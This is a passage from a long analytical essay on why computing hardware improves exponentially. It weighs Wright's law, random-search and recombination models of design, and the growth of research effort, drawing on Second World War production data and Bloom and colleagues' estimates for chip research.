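The transistor figures show how badly this can go wrong. The table assumes that *ε* is 1, so a 1% price cut raises sales by 1%. It compares a world in which nobody learns from production with one in which all progress comes from learning.

| | No learning | Only learning |
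|---|---|---|
| Outside progress, *a* | 49.8% a year | none |
| True value of *w* | 0 | 0.849 |
| Growth of sales at constant prices, *d* | 8.4% a year | 8.8% a year |
| Resulting growth of production | 58.2% a year | 58.3% a year |
| Resulting fall in cost | 49.8% a year | 49.5% a year |

A researcher could not tell these worlds apart by their average growth rates, and both closely match the real transistor figures. In the first, the researcher would measure *w* as 0.498 / 0.582 = 0.86 and conclude that each doubling of production cut costs by 45%, even though production had no effect on costs.

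The two worlds would respond very differently to a change in demand. In the learning world, 8.8% annual growth in demand becomes 58% annual growth in production, because lower costs raise sales and higher sales lower costs. This is the virtuous cycle that The Chip Letter described, and it can produce exponential improvement without any outside progress. But the growth rate is very sensitive to *ε*. If *ε* rose from 1 to 1.1, production would grow by 133% a year instead of 58%, and if *wε* reached 1, growth would keep accelerating. Without learning, the same change in *ε* would not affect how fast costs fall.

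That is a problem for the view that learning explains nearly all of the improvement in transistors. Buyers' response to lower prices surely changed as the main customers shifted from the military to businesses and then to households. A loop this strong should have turned those changes into large swings in the growth rate. The measured rate varied, but probably less than this model suggests. Its steadiness is easier to understand if learning was weaker and some of the improvement came from outside progress.

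### The Second World War as an experiment

To separate the two directions of causation, researchers need a case where price didn't determine how much people bought. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found one in American military production during the Second World War, when the army bought tanks because it needed them at the front. In March 1942, the War Production Board listed its criteria for placing contracts, with speed of delivery first and no mention of price. An Army review board wrote the next year that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

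The war also helped to separate the effect of production from the effect of time, because output rose very fast, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative production did not follow a smooth exponential. Ford's production of the M-20 armoured car, for example, started in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and dropped sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car kept falling more or less throughout, which fits learning better than economies of scale.

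The researchers assembled three data sets and, for each, estimated how changes in cost depended on changes in cumulative production and on a steady time trend. The trend represents whatever made all products cheaper regardless of how many anyone built, such as better materials or methods from other industries.

| Data | Monthly fall in cost | Cost cut per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
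|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Cumulative production, which economists call experience, therefore accounts for about 67%, 40% and 46% of the fall. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes experience and outside progress as important "in roughly similar proportions". Once the researchers allowed for both, the monthly rate of output made almost no difference.

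This is the best evidence that making more of something lowers its cost, though the split between experience and time is only approximate. The researchers had to estimate how much firms had produced before the war, and under other plausible estimates, time often accounted for more of the fall in cost, up to about 70%. Assuming that experience fades had a similar effect. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared when each branch was given its own time trend, though that estimate was too uncertain to rule out the original one. Demand was also not completely independent of cost, since an efficient firm could hope for more orders.

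The result that gives experience the largest role measures only labour, so some of the gain it credits to experience may come from new machinery. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a study of Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. The study found that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning because it had poor data on equipment.

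Boeing's main plant in Seattle is a counterexample to the armoured car. Mishina studied its production of the B-17 bomber, whose basic design barely changed after mass production began. The first five production bombers, in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316. Boeing then cut output as it prepared the plant for a newer bomber, and the figure rose to 21,357 by December. Cumulative production can only go up, so Wright's law alone cannot explain this 39% increase in labour per bomber. Disruption from the changeover may explain some of the increase, but the case suggests that part of what looks like learning depends on running a factory at full speed.

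This evidence doesn't give a figure for chips. Mass-producing a fixed bomber design is very different from inventing one generation of chips after another, so there is no good reason to assume that time and experience contribute equally to both. If the equal wartime split did hold for transistors, though, the consequences would be large. Halving the growth of their cumulative production, from 58% to 29% a year, would leave the yearly fall in cost near 50% if the fall depended only on time, but reduce it to 37% if time and experience contributed equally and to 25% if it depended only on experience.

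### Improvement before production

Some technologies improve a great deal before anyone sells them. Funk and Magee (2015) examined 13 such technologies in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*. Cost and performance improved because researchers created new materials, changed processes and made features smaller, which are also the main ways chips have improved.

Wright's law is compatible with a lot of progress before the first sale if prototypes count as production. Going from one prototype to 1,024 takes ten doublings, which would cut the cost by 89% at Wright's original rate. But Funk and Magee attribute the improvements to deliberate research, not to practice at a repeated task. If every laboratory sample counts, cumulative production becomes little more than a rough measure of effort.

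A better reply is that production can encourage research. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe a study of a chemical producer in which cost and experience were most closely linked for products that had their own research projects. The firm had more to gain from research on products it expected to make in bulk. On this account, production still matters, but through research budgets rather than practice. The researchers could not separate these two effects in the wartime results because they had no monthly research figures for each product.

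### From tubes to transistors

The boldest use of Wright's law for computing treats all switches as a single product. In Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics*, Walden Rhines, then head of the chip-design software firm Mentor Graphics, plots the cost of a switch against the total number ever made. He puts mechanical switches, vacuum tubes and transistors on one line, and calls Moore's law a special case of the learning curve. If he is right, the changes in hardware that made the doubling puzzling hardly matter.

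One objection is that experience making tubes should not help anyone make transistors. Even between similar products, experience carries over only partly. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a study by Irwin and Klenow, which found that experience carried over between generations for only two of seven DRAM chips. *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, found that only part of a firm's experience transferred from one generation of an aircraft to the next, and that experience faded over time.

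Part of the answer is that a computer is more than its switches. Designers of transistor computers could reuse what they knew about logic circuits, memory and programming, and sell to customers who already wanted computers. But this experience doesn't make an individual transistor cheaper, which is what Rhines plots.

Wright's law can also hold across a change of hardware if the count of cumulative production restarts at zero. Few units of a new product have been made, so its first doublings come quickly. A maker that goes from 1,000 transistors to a million has gone through about ten doublings, perhaps in a few years, while an established tube maker would need far longer to double its own total ten times. This version of the law therefore predicts fast progress after each change of hardware. But it doesn't specify the new product's starting cost, and transistors could have started out far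 too expensive ever to reach those volumes.

Rhines's chart cannot show which version is right. At the growth rate in Lafond and colleagues' data, transistors made more than ten years earlier make up only about 0.3% of the total. The vacuum tubes would soon be an even smaller share, so after the first few years the line would look almost the same whether or not he counted them.

Rhines also expects costs to fall more slowly once total production becomes very large. Under Wright's law, the size of the total does not matter, only how fast it doubles. If production grows more slowly, costs will fall more slowly too. Because costs have always fallen before, he is confident that some technology, perhaps carbon nanotubes, will deliver the remaining cuts. But Wright's law describes past costs, and it gives little reason to expect the next technology to follow the same trend without an explanation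 of why each doubling should cut costs by the same percentage. Some models of random search for better designs try to provide that explanation.

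## Random search for better designs

Costs may follow Wright's law because engineers improve products by trial and error. When a product is new and poor, many changes would make it better, so engineers soon find one. As the product improves, fewer changes still help, and each success takes longer to find. Simple models of this process produce a curve with the same form as Wright's law.

### Keeping the best design so far

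Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, assumed that people search at random within a fixed pool of possible techniques. In the simplest version, every technique has a cost between 0 and 1, and all costs in that range are equally likely. A factory's staff try one technique after another and keep the cheapest so far. After *t* attempts, its average cost is

*c*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *t*)

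The next attempt, number *t* + 1, has a 1 in *t* + 1 chance of beating all the others, because each attempt is equally likely to be the cheapest. When costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of beating a cost of 0.1 is 0.1, and in general the chance of beating a cost of *c* is *c*. The lowest cost found after *t* attempts must therefore average 1 / (*t* + 1).

The average cost falls to 0.1 after nine attempts, 0.01 after 99 and 0.001 after 999. Each success halves the cost on average, but halving the cost halves the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Cost therefore follows a power law, roughly halving each time the total number of attempts doubles.

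Muth pointed out that random search also fits other features of factory data. Improvement is irregular, it can start more slowly than the power law implies, and it eventually stops, as it must if the pool of techniques is fixed.

The costs do not have to be evenly spread, but how quickly they fall depends on how rare the very cheap techniques are. Suppose the share of techniques that cost less than *c* is proportional to *c*<sup>*γ*</sup> when *c* is small. An even spread means that *γ* (gamma) is 1. If *γ* is 2, techniques that cost less than half the current cost are a quarter as common as techniques that cost less than the current cost, so halving the cost takes four times as many attempts.

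### When parts depend on one another

Most products have many parts, and a change to one often forces changes to others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, by McNerney, Farmer, Redner and Trancik, extends Muth's model to such products. A product has *n* components, each with its own cost, and a component can also be a step in a process. Moving a box across a room, for instance, might be a job for a forklift at first and for a conveyor belt later. Each component affects *d* components, counting itself. An attempt at improvement has four steps:

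1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the cluster of *d* components that it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

The last step makes entangled designs slow to improve, because a much cheaper component doesn't help if the change makes its neighbours more expensive. Suppose that new costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each component's cost has fallen to 0.1. If components are independent (*d* = 1), one attempt in ten succeeds. If each change affects three components, their new costs must add up to less than 0.3, which happens about once in 220 attempts. When each cost has halved to 0.05, a change succeeds about once in 1,800 attempts, an eighth as often.

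In general, halving the cost makes success 2<sup>*γd*</sup> times rarer, and over many attempts the total cost falls as

*c* ∝ *t*<sup>−1/(*γd*)</sup>

With *γd* = 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 21%, close to the 20% that Wright found for aeroplanes. Among products with the same *d*, the number of components does not affect this long-run rate, but products with more components take longer to reach it. McNerney and colleagues confirmed the long-run rate in simulations with 10 and 30 components.

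A power law is only weak support for random search, though, because other processes produce one too. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) argues that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on the task, not the learner. Practice gives an exponential curve in a uniform environment and a power law in one with many rare situations. On a chip production line, for example, engineers might fix each kind of defect soon after they first see it. If all kinds were equally common, each batch of chips would reveal about the same share of those that remained. If some were much rarer, the engineers would fix the common ones early and wait longer and longer to see the rest. Both curves describe progress per repetition, not progress per year.

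### Bottlenecks and jumps

Real components differ in how many others they affect. A component can improve through a change that starts with it or through a change to another component that affects it. Suppose changing a laptop's battery affects four components in all, but changing its charger affects only the charger and the battery. The battery then improves mostly through changes to the charger, and its difficulty is two instead of four.

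Each component's difficulty is the size of the smallest cluster that includes it. The hardest component eventually accounts for most of the product's cost, because all the others improve faster. McNerney and colleagues call the hardest component's difficulty the design complexity, *d*\*, and the long-run exponent becomes 1/(*γd*\*).

Progress is smoother when a design has more bottlenecks. McNerney and colleagues simulated several seven-component designs 50,000 times each. In one design, four components tied for hardest, with a difficulty of two. Their costs stayed comparable, so lucky and unlucky attempts largely averaged out and the total cost fell steadily. In another design, one component had a difficulty of four and the next hardest had two. The total cost barely moved for long periods, then dropped sharply whenever an attempt to improve the hardest component succeeded.

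Individual electronic components seem to improve in jumps. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues to track the best products on sale each year. For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, it looked for years in which the best available performance improved by more than about 26%. It found 63 bursts of improvement, 49 of which lasted a single year. Over the three-year periods it examined, the first year supplied 79% of the improvement on average, but this figure exaggerates the jumpiness because every period began with a large advance.

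The jumps were hard to predict. M'Hamdi and Jeong's forecasts became slightly worse when they added 20 measures of the market, including competition between manufacturers, to each capability's own history.

A computer depends on many such components. If they jump at different times and none dominates the cost, the whole machine can improve quite smoothly. This might help explain why the trend in computing looks steadier than that of any single part, but nobody has shown that computers have the pattern of dependencies this explanation requires.

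### Measuring how entangled a design is

Engineers record dependencies between components in a table called a design structure matrix. In principle, we could calculate *d*\* from these tables and check whether products with a higher *d*\* improve more slowly, but making the tables requires costly interviews with the engineers who built the product. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, knew of only one such table for a technology with a known rate of improvement.

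Instead, they took the 100 most-cited patents for each of 27 technologies and counted six words that often signal trouble between parts: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". Technologies whose patents used these words less often tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so this measure accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates.

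The relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, but the word count is a questionable measure of entanglement. Aircraft had the highest count, which makes sense, but CT scanners had the lowest and MRI machines were also near the bottom, even though both are intricate. The count might partly reflect how patent lawyers in each field write, or how old the field is. Even a perfect measure would only help explain why some technologies improve faster than others, not why one of them kept improving at a similar rate for decades.

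### From attempts to years

As with production in Wright's law, attempts must grow exponentially for cost to fall exponentially over time. If the number of attempts per year stays constant, each halving of cost takes longer than the last. When *γd*\* is 1, a technology that has been improving for 10 years needs another 10 to halve its cost, then 20 for the next halving and 40 for the one after. When *γd*\* is 3, the first halving takes 70 years.

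The table shows how fast the total number of attempts must grow for cost to halve every 1.5 years.

| *γd*\* | Increase in attempts needed to halve cost | Required growth in attempts | Increase in attempts over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 59% a year | about 10,000 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 152% a year | about 100 million times |
| 3 | 8 times | 300% a year | about a trillion times |

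The exponent in the last row, which fits Wright's aeroplanes, requires attempts to quadruple every year, and no research workforce could grow that fast for long. Even the first row, where components are independent, requires attempts to grow 59% a year. Better tools let each engineer try more designs, but they would have to improve extremely fast to make up for slower growth in the workforce.

Nobody has counted the attempts. McNerney and colleagues list cumulative production, investment, research spending and time as possible substitutes, and note that researchers disagree about which is best. In Lafond and colleagues' data, with each doubling of cumulative production, the cost of transistors fell by 44% and the cost of beer by 15%. If production measures attempts, *γd*\* is about 1.2 for transistors and 4.3 for beer. Brewing is probably not several times as entangled as making transistors,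 so cheap designs may be rarer in brewing, or chip engineers may have tried many more designs for each unit they sold.

### Searching from where you are

All of this assumes that engineers make each attempt without using anything they already know. McNerney and colleagues concede that an intelligent designer should do better and suggest a version in which attempts start from the current design.

That change could remove the gap. Suppose every attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of cutting the current cost by 10%, however low the cost already is. The average cut is then 0.1% per attempt, and cost falls exponentially with the number of attempts. A constant number of attempts each year would be enough to make cost fall exponentially over time.

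For a few decades, shrinking transistors worked somewhat like this, since the same percentage reduction in length brought the same percentage gain at any size. Transistors are also quite entangled, so randomly changing one dimension at a time would mostly have failed, but engineers could use Dennard's rules to change everything together. In the model's terms, this knowledge reduced *d*\* from a high value to nearly 1. Each attempt still became more expensive, as the rising cost of factories shows, so the same percentage gain took more effort at each step.

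Evidence from other fields suggests that real search falls between these two extremes. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, collected 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconductors, protein structures, programming contests and Formula 1 racing, and counted how often an attempt set a new record. With random draws from a fixed pool, the number of records grows like the logarithm of attempts, so a million attempts produce only about 14. If every attempt had the same chance of success, records would grow in proportion to attempts. In all nine domains, records grew faster than logarithmically but slower than proportionally. Records also came in clusters, and the longer a task had gone without one, the longer the next one took.

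To explain this, Yin and Wang assume that some attempts start from scratch while others try to improve one component of the best existing solution. After each success, people move on to the next component, which may have plenty of room to improve, so one record makes another more likely. The number of records then grows roughly as *n* / ln *n* after *n* attempts, however rare the fresh starts are. This is good evidence against Muth's fixed pool as a general description of research. But none of the nine domains is computing hardware, and the model predicts how many records occur but not how large each improvement is.

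### Combining ingredients

Economists have a similar problem explaining why productivity grows exponentially. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models research as drawing ideas at random and using only the best one so far. In this model, productivity grows exponentially if the number of draws does and the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, at least among the best ones. In a Pareto distribution, doubling the required quality always cuts the share of ideas that qualify by the same factor.

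Muth's model already contains this assumption. If performance is the inverse of cost and costs are spread evenly, the share of very good designs halves each time the required performance doubles, so performance follows a Pareto distribution.

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) asks whether such an unusual distribution is necessary. In most familiar distributions, extremely good outcomes are much rarer. If quality follows an exponential distribution, for example, the quality of the best of *K* draws grows only like log *K*, so going from a thousand draws to a million doubles it. If the number of draws grew exponentially, performance would rise by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage.

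Jones's solution is to treat ideas as recipes, because the number of recipes grows much faster than the number of ingredients. If a recipe can include or leave out each of *N* ingredients, there are 2<sup>*N*</sup> recipes. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, 20 make about a million and 40 make about a trillion. Doubling the number of ingredients doubles log *K*, and so doubles the quality of the best recipe. Exponential growth in ingredients therefore gives exponential growth in performance.

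The result depends on how quickly very good recipes become rare:

| Distribution of quality | Best of *K* recipes grows like | Performance over time if *N* grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | log *K* | Exponential, at the same rate as *N* |
| Normal | √(log *K*) | Exponential, at half the rate of *N* |
| Lognormal | *e*<sup>√(log *K*)</sup> | Faster than exponential |
| Gompertz | log(log *K*) | The same amount each year |

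Nobody knows which row applies to computer designs, and the rows differ greatly. For performance to double every 1.5 years, the number of ingredients would have to grow by 59% a year under the exponential distribution and by 152% a year under the normal. In Jones's model, that growth ultimately comes from having more researchers. If adding an ingredient never gets easier or harder, the number of researchers has to grow just as fast. It could grow more slowly if earlier ingredients made it much easier to add new ones, but the model does not explain why they would.

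The model also requires researchers to find the best of an astronomical number of recipes. The economist George Akerlof reportedly objected that most combinations are like chicken ice cream. Jones replies that this helps, because people can reject bad combinations at once, as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. That seems right for obviously bad ideas, but a chip design can look sensible and still fail in the factory. Jones also assumes that the recipes' qualities are independent, but two recipes that share nearly all their ingredients will probably perform alike.

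Jones tested the model on patents and publications. If good ideas follow Kortum's Pareto distribution, each one is a large improvement, and a constant number a year is enough for steady growth. If they follow a distribution with a thinner tail, each improvement is small and the yearly number has to grow. American inventors received about 40,000 US patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's distribution. But they received 186,000 in 2019. Changes in patent law may explain part of this rise. Even so, a separate measure of breakthrough patents in computers and electronics grew 9.1% a year between 1950 and 2002.

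This evidence favours Jones over Kortum, but it concerns the number of inventions. Jones did not test whether the performance of computing hardware follows from the number of ingredients, and it is not obvious what would count as an ingredient of a computer.

Recombination is easier to study in drugs, because chemists can list the groups of atoms that make up a molecule. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, found that 79% of new patented anti-allergy drugs between 1990 and 2010 were new combinations of groups already in use, while 13% introduced a new group. This shows that recombination is common in one field, but Teng describes the evidence for combinatorial growth in general as thin.

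### Waiting for the last requirement

In the appendix to their 2011 paper, Nagy and colleagues derive an exponential in time without counting attempts at all. They suppose that an innovation has many independent requirements and arrives only when inventors have met the last one. *F*(*t*) is the probability that it has arrived by time *t*, and its unit cost is

*c*(*t*) = −ln *F*(*t*)

This formula follows from assuming that cost is never negative, that it falls as *F* rises, and that the costs of independent technologies add up. The probability that several independent technologies have all arrived is the product of their separate probabilities, and the logarithm is the function that turns a product into a sum.

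Once inventors have met most of the requirements, −ln *F* is approximately the expected number still unmet. If that number halves every 1.5 years, then so does cost.

Statisticians have shown that the largest of many independent random numbers usually follows one of three distributions. Here the largest number is the date when inventors meet the last requirement. The Gumbel distribution applies when long delays are rare, and it gives exponential growth in performance. The reversed Weibull distribution applies when there is a final date by which inventors will have met every requirement. Growth is then faster than exponential, and performance becomes infinite on that date. The Fréchet distribution applies when extremely long delays are fairly common. Performance then grows as a power of time, which is slower than exponential growth.

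The derivation has had only a weak test against computing data. It leads to the same flexible curve that Nagy and colleagues fitted to their six record series, two of which measure computation. All six fits imply the reversed Weibull distribution. Because the derivation was meant to account for that curve, the curve's fit to the data is not independent evidence for the derivation.

The assumptions are also hard to accept. There is no engineering reason why the cost of a computation should equal the logarithm of a probability. And the exponential case assumes that the number of unmet requirements falls by a constant percentage each year, which is close to assuming what needs to be explained.

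### Ideas that produce more ideas

In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee propose a reason why the number of attempts would grow. In their model, inventors make new ideas by combining pairs of old ones, and each new idea can then be used in further combinations. At each step, every idea takes part in one attempted combination on average, so there are half as many attempts as ideas. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, the number of ideas grows exponentially, by 12.5% per step, and the number of attempts grows at the same rate.

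Ideas can still run out. In one simulation, Basnet and Magee started with 10 basic ideas and let each new idea use a basic idea at most once. Only 1,023 combinations were possible, so the number of ideas followed an S-curve and levelled off. They then added new basic ideas from time to time to represent scientific progress. Growth stayed exponential when these additions were frequent, even with only five basic ideas at the start. When they were rare, the number of ideas kept reaching a limit, and average growth fell to about a third of the normal rate.

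A technology's performance then improves at the logarithmic rate

*K*<sub>*J*</sub> = *A*<sub>*J*</sub>*K* / *d*<sub>*J*</sub>

*K* is the growth rate of ideas and is the same for all technologies. *d*<sub>*J*</sub> measures how much a technology's components affect one another, as in McNerney and colleagues' model. *A*<sub>*J*</sub> measures how strongly performance responds to a change in size. As transistors shrink, computing per unit of volume rises with roughly the third power of the reduction in length. For combustion engines, the corresponding exponent is about one.

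Of these theories, only this one includes anything specific to computer chips. Chips have improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines, and the difference in *A*<sub>*J*</sub> accounts for a factor of three. Engines would have to be about 2.3 times as entangled as chips to account for the rest. That is plausible, but Basnet and Magee acknowledge that comparing two technologies is not a rigorous test.

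Exponential growth still depends on increasing effort. Every existing idea gets a new attempt at each step, so inventors must make more attempts as ideas accumulate. Basnet and Magee say that growth would otherwise stall. In support, they cite the roughly exponential growth in patents, research spending and engineering graduates.

Basnet and Magee's formula does make the required growth more believable. If the third power also applied to computing per dollar, a doubling every 1.5 years would need ideas to grow by 17% a year with *d*<sub>*J*</sub> = 1, or 59% with *d*<sub>*J*</sub> = 3. In McNerney and colleagues' model, the corresponding rates are 59% and 300%. But the lower rates also assume that 1% more successful ideas make a chip's features about 1% smaller, a simplification for which Basnet and Magee give no data.

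## Growing research effort and better tools

Research spending is easier to measure than the number of designs that engineers try, and economists have found that chip companies' research has grown enormously. The doubling may have stayed regular because companies put more and more effort into a problem that kept getting harder. Engineers also had better computers each year, which may have offset some of the difficulty.

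### Harder problems and more researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, describe the race between effort and difficulty with an equation:

growth rate of *A* = *αS* / *A*<sup>*β*</sup>

*A* is the level of the technology, here the number of transistors on a chip. *S* is research effort, *α* is a constant, and *β* (beta) measures how quickly progress gets harder. When *β* is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep *A* growing by the same percentage forever. When *β* is 1, the same researchers add a fixed number of transistors each year, so percentage growth keeps falling.

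Growth is constant only if *S* and *A*<sup>*β*</sup> grow at the same rate. Since *A*<sup>*β*</sup> grows *β* times as fast as *A*,

*g*<sub>*A*</sub> = *g*<sub>*S*</sub> / *β*

where *g*<sub>*A*</sub> and *g*<sub>*S*</sub> are the logarithmic growth rates of *A* and *S*. If effort grows by 7% a year and *β* is 0.2, *A* grows by 35% a year, which is a doubling every two years.

Growth settles at this rate from any starting point. If *A* grows faster than the formula implies, difficulty rises faster than effort and growth slows. If *A* grows more slowly, effort rises faster than difficulty and growth speeds up. With the figures above, a one-off doubling of effort would double the growth rate at first, but about half of the extra growth would fade within six years. *A* would end up 32 times as high as on its old path, or about ten years ahead. Any steady growth rate in effort is therefore enough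 to keep the doubling time constant.

### Eighteen times the effort

To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate the share spent on semiconductors. They divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, though companies spent some of it on equipment and materials.

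By this measure, effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. The team assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant 35% a year. If *β* were 0, the 18-fold increase in effort would have made the counts double about every 40 days by 2014.

Dividing 6.8% by 35% gives a *β* of about 0.2, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. The equation implies that if effort had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have grown about 1,000-fold by 2014 instead of about three-million-fold, and would by then have been doubling only about every eight years.

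A *β* of 0.2 is very low. Bloom and colleagues estimate 3.4 for the productivity of the whole US economy and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. Doubling research effort eventually raises transistor counts 32-fold, but it raises the economy's productivity by only about 23%. This helps to explain why chips improved so much faster than most things. Output per chip researcher fell quickly because rapid growth in effort carried the industry through many doublings, each only a little harder than the last. The fall therefore doesn't show that chips were an unusually hard field.

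The size of the increase depends on whose research counts. The last column below divides each growth rate by 35%.

| What counts as effort | Rise from 1971 to 2014 | Yearly growth | Implied *β* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 |
| Only the semiconductor share of every firm's research | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 |
| The same, with half weight for conglomerates and some newer firms | 11-fold | 5.6% | 0.16 |
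| All research by chip firms, with half weight for conglomerates and some newer firms | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 |
| Intel's semiconductor research alone | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 |

The figure for Intel mostly reflects the growth of one company, which accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. The other estimates all imply a large increase, but they have changed between drafts. The team put the rise at 78-fold in mid-2017 and at 18-fold a few months later. The version published in 2020 kept the 18-fold figure.

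### Objections to the measure

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on Bloom and colleagues' definition of an idea as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, each researcher would have produced about 64,000 times as many ideas in 2014 as in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues that, after some 25 doublings, it is hardly surprising that the next one takes many more people than the first did.

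Both are right that "harder to find" is a loose description. Bloom and colleagues themselves suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. But whether exponential growth is getting harder is the relevant question here, and the choice of definition does not affect the equation. With a *β* of 0.2, each researcher adds far more transistors a year than before but increases the count by a far smaller percentage.

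Guzey and colleagues also doubt the 18-fold figure itself. They show that four assumptions would be enough to reverse it:

- Counting only semiconductor research cuts the rise to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues found.
- If half of that research now concerns other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is 4-fold.
- If the most talented people have moved to software, so that the average chip researcher has a quarter as many ideas, there is no rise at all.
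- If older, more bureaucratic firms make research twice as hard, effort has in effect halved.

They don't believe that effort stayed constant, and the later assumptions are weaker than the earlier ones. Bloom and colleagues already allow for some loss of talent, because they divide spending by wages and less able researchers should earn less. The fourth assumption concerns why progress takes more effort. If large firms have become inefficient, a doubling still takes more effort than it used to, but a better-run competitor might bring that effort back down.

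A post on the blog Nintil notes that Intel dominates the spending data and suggests that some companies may have got worse at research. Intel had trouble with its 10-nanometre chips while TSMC was producing comparable ones, which fits this suggestion. The post also questions the inclusion of companies such as Broadcom and Analog Devices, which may never have made a chip that appears on a chart of Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues also mention that established firms may now be doing more research to defend their market position.

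Like the exponent in Wright's law, *β* is calculated from two average growth rates, so it is not evidence that effort causes progress. A better test is whether progress sped up when effort did. In Nordhaus's data, the cost of computing fell 3.4 times as fast between 1985 and 1995 as in the decade before. With a *β* of 0.2, effort would have had to rise about ninefold between the middle of one decade and the middle of the next to produce this speedup. In Bloom and colleagues' data, effort only doubled over an average decade. The comparison is rough because their *β* is for transistor counts, not cost, but growing effort seems a poor explanation for the speedup.

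The data also start in 1971, so they don't cover relays and tubes. A new hardware technology might make progress easy again for a while, in which case *β* would describe silicon chips and not computing as a whole.

### Why effort would grow steadily

Even if the equation is right, it replaces one puzzle with another: why research effort grew by about 7% a year for four decades.

Bloom and colleagues suggest that because chips are useful in almost every industry, demand for them grew fast enough to make increasingly difficult research worth paying for. If demand grew steadily for reasons unrelated to improvements in the chips, the doubling time would be constant. But people surely wanted more chips partly because the chips kept improving, and in that case a constant doubling time depends on a more delicate balance between growing demand and the rising difficulty of research.

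If research budgets grow only because each doubling brings in more sales, each doubling has to raise the budget by about 14% to keep the doubling time at two years. After 21 doublings, the doubling time would be about 4.6 years if each doubling raised the budget by 10%, and about nine months if each raised it by 20%. The increase doesn't have to be exactly 14%, since the doubling time of computing per dollar has varied a lot. But this account includes no mechanism that would bring the doubling time back to two years after it drifts.

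Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the future of AI, mentions another possibility in a discussion below his essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). Buyers might care about the percentage improvement in a computer, however fast computers already are. Intel would then spend just enough to deliver a certain percentage improvement. Effort would rise in step with difficulty because managers adjusted it.

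This explains the steadiness better than growing demand does. It also fits the doubts about the MicroTech 2000 plan, which were about the cost of going faster, not whether it was possible. But it makes research effort a result of the pace rather than its cause. Buyers, competitors and the industry's targets would set the pace, and effort would determine only the cost of keeping up.

These accounts differ on what happens when sales fall. If budgets drive progress, a slump should slow it, but if firms spend whatever the next generation takes, they should keep up the pace and devote a larger share of their revenue to research. On either account, growth in research effort has to slow at some point, because chip research cannot outgrow the economy forever. If that growth slowed to 2% a year, the equation implies that transistor counts would eventually double only every seven years.

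### Kurzweil's feedback argument

Counting researchers leaves out their tools. Kurzweil (2020), in *15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near*, argues that technology speeds up because each generation helps people build the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas engineers now use computers to work out many details of the next generation's design. He also describes a second feedback loop, in which better computers attract more money, which pays for further improvement.

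He puts this into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. *V* is computing power per dollar and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. In the simplest version, power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

*V* = *c*<sub>1</sub>*W* and *dW*/*dt* = *c*<sub>2</sub>*V*

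Substituting the first equation into the second gives *dW*/*dt* = *c*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub>*W*. Knowledge and computing power therefore both grow exponentially at the rate *c*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub>.

Kurzweil then supposes that the resources people devote to computing, *N*, also grow exponentially, and that knowledge grows in proportion to *N* times *V*. The growth rate of knowledge is now proportional to *N*, so it rises exponentially too, which makes growth double exponential. (The formula in Kurzweil's essay of 2001 has a slip. It reduces to an exponential of *t*<sup>2</sup>, whose growth rate rises by the same amount each year.)

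The table leaves out most of the constants. The last row is not in the appendix but follows from the same algebra.

| Assumption | Equation | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge grows in proportion to computing power | *dW*/*dt* = *W* | Exponential |
| Resources also grow exponentially | *dW*/*dt* = *e*<sup>*ct*</sup>*W* | Double exponential |
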